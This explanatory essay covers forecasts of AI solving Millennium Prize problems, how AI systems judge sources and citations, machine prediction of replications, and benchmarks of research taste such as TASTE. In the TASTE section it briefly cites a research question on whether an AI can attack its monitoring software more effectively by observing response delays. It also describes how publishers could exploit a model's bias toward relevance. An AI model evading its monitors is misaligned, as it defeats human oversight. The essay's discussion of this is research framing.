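In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Individual experts differed much more than the groups did. For 2030, the top quarter of experts gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less.

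The first solution came less than a year after the survey closed. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day.

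Under the panel's rules, an expert's forecast of 10% by 2027 will count as right, even though it may look badly wrong. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and its rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. So a proof from late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, had read those rules. In the institute's interview, Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The table compares Brier scores if Clay recognizes one of the solutions between 2028 and 2030, or not until the 2030s. The later date is realistic because Clay took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems solved before 2026.

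| | Median expert | Mayland | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay recognizes a solution by 2030 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Clay recognizes a solution between 2031 and 2040 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The mathematics is the same in both rows, but the median expert scores slightly worse than someone who always answers 50% in the first and very well in the second. The scores also average three deadlines for a single event, so they reveal little about anyone's skill. (The panel must also judge whether the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have happened without AI.)

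The rules also make the original forecasts hard to interpret. An expert who thought AI had a 50% chance of proving one of the problems in time, and that Clay then had a 40% chance of recognizing the proof by 2030, would have answered 20%. So would an expert who trusted Clay to act quickly but gave AI only a 20% chance. In their written explanations, many experts with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, while many others doubted that this kind of AI could ever produce the necessary ideas. The panel's median combines both groups, though only the second was wrong about AI.

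The wording of a forecasting question can decide whether a result counts. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system to work *independently* and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, but it doesn't require approval from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Alpöge's work with Claude might count for the panel but not for Metaculus.

### When the famous person was nearly right

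Many panelists with high forecasts for the Millennium question relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland considered the statement the biggest influence on his forecast, and described the task as deciding whether Hassabis was "a serious person".

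Hassabis's prediction was about two months early, and another company achieved the result first. By contrast, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, whom one panelist cited, had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. In this case, a reader who trusted the leading institution in the field over a company with something to sell would have been misled. Hassabis stood to gain from optimism, but he also knew about unpublished research that outsiders didn't.

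One good prediction doesn't establish that company leaders are reliable. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects prominent public predictions about AI, and by September 2026 it had judged five. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the claim that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

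All four of these failed predictions gave too early a date for AI's effects, whereas the tournament's participants expected AI to reach its test scores later than it did. Part of the difference may be the subject, since AI has tended to pass tests sooner than careful forecasters expected but to change workplaces later than famous enthusiasts predicted. This is a reason to be more skeptical of a celebrity's date for mass unemployment than of the same person's date for AI reaching a benchmark.

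The ledger covers only the "loudest" predictions and has no comparison group of little-known people, so it can't show whether fame makes forecasts worse. Tetlock was able to test this because the well-known and little-known experts in his study answered comparable questions with fixed deadlines. The panel could repeat that test on AI as its questions resolve, by comparing its members' scores with how often journalists quote them.

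## AI systems as judges of sources and research

AI systems increasingly decide which pages people read. A chatbot that answers from the web picks a handful of sources out of thousands, and the user rarely sees the rest. If it picks them by links or citations, its choice is no better a guide to reliability than those signals are. To be a useful judge, it has to find evidence of reliability in the text itself.

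### Counting correct facts instead of links

Google built its search engine on PageRank, a popularity signal that gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google team tried to rate websites by the accuracy of their facts instead.

Sixteen programs read more than two billion pages and extracted 2.8 billion statements in a fixed form, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Nobody could check that many by hand, so the team estimated the truth of the statements and the accuracy of the sites together:

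1. Assume that every site is right 80% of the time.
2. For each question, such as Obama's nationality, calculate how probable each answer is, given which sites state it.
3. Re-estimate each site's accuracy as the average probability of its statements.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose a question has one right answer and ten wrong ones. A site that is right 80% of the time gives the right answer with probability 0.8 and any particular wrong answer with probability 0.02, so each site that gives an answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 40. If four such sites answer USA and two answer Kenya, the odds are 40 × 40, or 1,600 to 1, for USA over Kenya. The estimated accuracy of the two sites that answered Kenya then falls, so their answers count for less on every other question.

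The calculation assumes that the sites are independent. If four sites had copied a wrong answer from one another and two independent sites had the right one, the method would favor the wrong answer by 1,600 to 1. Counting the four copies as one source would favor the right answer by 40 to 1. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found a way to detect copying across billions of sources, so anyone who wants to mislead such a system can publish the same false statement on several sites. Copying can also mislead it unintentionally, as it would have with the many articles that repeated one colonel's story about a drone attacking its operator.

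The programs misread pages far more often than the pages themselves were wrong. To keep a misreading from counting against a site, the team's model also estimated the reliability of each program. The team tested the results on 1.3 billion statements that it could label true or false using Freebase, a public database of facts, and simple rules, such as that no athlete weighs more than 1,000 pounds. Only 11.5% of these statements were true.

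When every site started with an assumed accuracy of 80%, two versions of the method had average squared errors of 0.105 and 0.090. Giving every statement an 11.5% chance of being true would have produced an error of about 0.102, so agreement among sites did not help much by itself. Setting the starting accuracies from Freebase reduced the errors to 0.054 and 0.059. Part of that improvement may be circular, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to measure the errors.

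The team then compared estimated accuracy with PageRank for 2,000 randomly chosen sites and found the two nearly unrelated ("almost orthogonal"). Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. Errors in the accuracy estimates would make any real relationship look weaker, so links may be slightly more informative than they appear here.

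The team also checked by hand 100 sites with estimated accuracy above 90% and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the sampled facts were trivial, off topic or misread by the programs, not because they were false. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accurate sites can therefore be obscure, but showing that they are more obscure than inaccurate ones would require the same count for sites in general.

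The method suits facts that have one short answer, such as a data center's water use last year, provided everyone measured it the same way. It would not suit the claim that a model deceived its testers, because the answer depends on the prompts, the number of runs and what counts as deception.

### What language models cite

Researchers have found that language models favor famous work, even though a model can read a whole argument and could in principle judge a claim on its evidence. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models generated reference lists. The models strongly favored highly cited papers, as well as recent papers, papers with short titles and papers from prestigious journals and conferences. The paper also summarizes research showing that models recommend incremental work more than work that disrupts a field.

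In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with human authors sentence by sentence. They hid the citations in 1,746 papers from leading conferences on language technology and had six models write replacement sentences, producing more than 63,000 passages to compare. The models again cited popular papers more than the human authors had. They also cited less critically. Their bias toward popular and older papers was stronger in passages where the human author had cited a paper to draw a contrast. In those passages, the human authors more often cited recent, little-known work.

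The two experiments had different results on the age of papers, with Algaba and colleagues finding a preference for recent ones, possibly because writing a reference list is a different task from filling a gap in someone else's argument. Both found a preference for highly cited papers, which matters more for reliability. Citation counts are nearly useless for predicting whether a social science finding will replicate, so favoring highly cited papers doesn't make a model more likely to pick sound ones. Less critical citing adds to the problem, since human authors already mention a failed replication in only about one in eight citations of the failed work.

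A model may cite a famous paper simply because its training data mention the paper often, so the citation doesn't necessarily show that the model would rate the paper as reliable. If researchers ask the model for sources and copy its suggestions into their own articles, the paper's citation count rises without anyone having assessed it again.

The models improved on human habits in one way, by drawing on authors who were more distant in the network of co-authors. People often cite authors close to them in that network, especially for support. A model could therefore help a researcher find relevant work outside a circle of colleagues who tend to agree.

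### What persuades a model, and who can supply it

AI search often has to choose between pages that contradict each other. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein tested how models make this choice on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

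Relevance is useful for finding pages but is a poor guide to which of them are right. A publisher can easily make a page look relevant by putting the likely question in a heading and answering it in the next sentence. An AI system may therefore favor a press release that opens with an unqualified "yes" over a careful report on AI incidents that spends three pages on definitions.

Newer models may weigh evidence better, but publishers will adapt to whatever the models reward. If AI search began to favor pages with references, publishers would add references, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The added references might do little to make the pages more reliable. *The China Study*, a popular nutrition book, cited its sources accurately and still scored 48% for its central claims. Features that are harder for a dishonest publisher to produce than an honest one, such as working code and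 raw transcripts, would remain more reliable signals, because anyone can run the code or redo the counts from the transcripts.

### Machines that predict replications

Replication directly tests whether AI can judge research. SCORE, the US program that tested social science claims, commissioned both human and machine forecasts. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), by the developers of SCORE's three AI systems, reports that the systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not.

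The designs included a market in which programs traded with each other, a model based on features that people could interpret, and methods that mapped a paper's arguments or its links to other knowledge. The teams built all three systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim, because they had few actual replications to learn from. The systems matched the overall spread of the experts' judgments modestly well, but a system can do that and still be useless for choosing between two papers. For example, if experts give half of all claims a 40% chance of replicating and half a 70% chance, a program that assigns the same numbers at random matches the spread perfectly.

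The experts did much better. Zimmer (2026), writing in The New York Times, reports that they were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told Zimmer that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive" but might contain some signal.

In 2025, the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, in which outside teams received data from past replications and gave each new claim a probability of replicating. Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. The table combines the results the center published after each round. The last column compares the fifth of predictions with the highest probabilities to the fifth with the lowest.

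| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate, highest fifth minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Between the first two rounds, the center released the first round's outcomes for teams to train on. In round 2, about 78% of the claims with the highest predictions replicated, compared with 33% of those with the lowest. Claims that replicated were about 2.9 times as likely as those that didn't to have a prediction in the top fifth. In round 3, the figures were 61% and 29%, and this likelihood ratio fell to about 1.8.

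The third round was a harder and more realistic test because its claims came from a different project, on health behavior. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had grown used to the earlier replication rates, which were up to nine points higher. That can explain only a little of the decline. If every prediction is ten points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.1², or 0.01, which would move a team from 0.245 to 0.255. Several teams scored considerably worse than that. They were confident about the wrong claims, and the center found that claims with very high predictions replicated much less often than predicted.

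All of these results somewhat overstate the machines' performance, because the center represented each team by whichever of its models scored best in that round. Nobody could have known in advance which model that would be. In the third round, all 15 teams made predictions about the same 41 claims, so the top fifth of a team's predictions contains only about eight.

Checking a finding's p-value is much simpler than using a prediction system and may work as well. In the replications that Gordon and colleagues pooled, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 46 percentage points more often than the rest. That gap covers every finding, whereas the gaps for the prediction systems compare only their most and least confident predictions. The claims were different, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but a reader without access to a prediction system loses little by looking up the p-value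 instead.

The center wants automated scores consistently below 0.20 before it would consider them a viable way to evaluate research. This is demanding because the human prediction market that Chandrashekar and colleagues ran on famous psychology findings scored 0.22.

In recent live experiments, programs trained on hundreds of past replications traded in the same markets as people. These mixed markets usually did at least as well as markets of programs alone, which suggests that people contribute something the programs lack. Anyone who already has a panel of experts would find it more useful to know whether the programs also improve on people, which requires a comparison with people trading alone.

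### Research skill when experiments keep the score

AI systems look much stronger when they can run experiments instead of only reading about them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight research problems typical of AI development. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried out the work. Every model used the same coding agent, so programming skill did not decide the outcome. The runs could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

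Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed about 43% as much computation to reach the same result. The plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37 times, which is wide because there were only eight problems.

In this test, the model could use experimental results to correct a bad guess, and the problems were set in advance. Choosing a worthwhile problem appears to be harder for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

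Scoring a model's choice of research question is difficult, and some tests fall back on popularity. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they accumulate citations and treats that as a measure of how much they helped the field, so a model could do well by predicting which topics will be fashionable. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with research published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions of later work but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test also rewards agreement with other researchers, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a miss.

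### Choosing between AI safety proposals

AI safety research often lacks even those measures, because much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. AI companies nevertheless hope to automate some of this research, and an automated researcher would have to judge which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested 19 models on predicting which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would be right 77% of the time.

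Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. The team started with 93 real proposals from a fellowship program at Anthropic and had the model work out what questions might have led to them. The final set had 45 questions, including some the team wrote, and the model produced three new proposals for each. One question was whether an AI system can attack the software that monitors it more effectively after observing details such as delays in its responses.

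Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each set of three proposals, four researchers each read and scored the set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They spent about ten minutes in total on each proposal.

At first they barely agreed. Before the discussions, two researchers who had scored the same proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterward was 49% overall. It reached 68% only when the researcher supplying the preference felt strongly confident after discussion. (The comparison was always with someone from the other pair, so people could not agree merely because they had talked to each other.)

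In 17% of cases, the disagreement arose because someone had misread the proposal. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave or whether a technique would work, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a project valuable.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clearest preferences. A pair of proposals qualified if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counted as the right answer. Four proposals appeared in a large share of the 166 qualifying pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

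The 77% estimate comes from comparing these answers with scores from researchers in the other discussion pair. Often nobody else had read both proposals, so the team took one person's score for the first and another person's for the second. The team excluded seven pairs that produced ties. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team removed to enforce the limit.

### What a score of 60% means

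The 19 models scored between 41% and 60% on the 92 pairs and averaged 52%, which is what guessing would produce. Someone who guesses on that many pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. The best of 19 random guessers would be expected to score about 60%, which is what Fable 5, the best model, scored.

Some signs suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it showed the same pattern when it scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it was right 69% of the time. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, far fewer than the nine or so expected from guessing.

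Each of those 18 pairs contained two answers to the same question, and the models tended to prefer the proposal that answered it more directly. The instructions had told both the human researchers and the models not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The bias resembles the reliance on relevance that Wan and colleagues found in 2024, and someone writing a proposal could exploit it just as easily.

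Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, even though the text was identical. The team averaged the results from both orders, but a user who asks once gets the result from only one. Showing the models examples of the researchers' past judgments helped some models but not others. Several learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, rather than how to recognize a good project.

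The labels limit the conclusions as much as the number of pairs does. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four of the ten supplied none, so a model's score depends largely on how well it predicts two people's taste. The other researchers agreed 77% of the time, which shows that these preferences are not merely personal. But all ten came through two closely connected organizations and may share assumptions that other safety researchers would reject.

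Range restriction may also make the models look worse. Opus 4.6, which scored 45%, had generated many more proposals than the team used and had helped filter them before any person saw them. The remaining proposals had already passed its own judgment, so it had little basis for telling them apart. A model might do better at the more common task of rejecting poor proposals from a mixed set.

The humans and the models also worked under different conditions, since the researchers had revised their scores after talking to a colleague, while each model answered alone. The results support the narrower claim that models predicted these preferences less well than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs.

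Among the 19 models, later releases did not consistently score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%, but the lowest of 19 scores could easily be that low by chance. A score reliably below 50% would mean that the model had detected a real difference between the proposals and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, as Fable 5 seems to have done when two proposals answered the same question. It would take about 200 independent pairs to reliably distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses, more than twice as many as the test contains.

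Testing more pairs would still only measure agreement with researchers. Someone would have to carry out the projects to find out whether the researchers were right. The team based its proposals on fellowship proposals that each call for one or two researchers for four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that scale, completing the 50 proposals in the test would take 17 to 33 years of one person's work and up to $3 million in computing. Researchers would then have to agree on which results had made AI safer.
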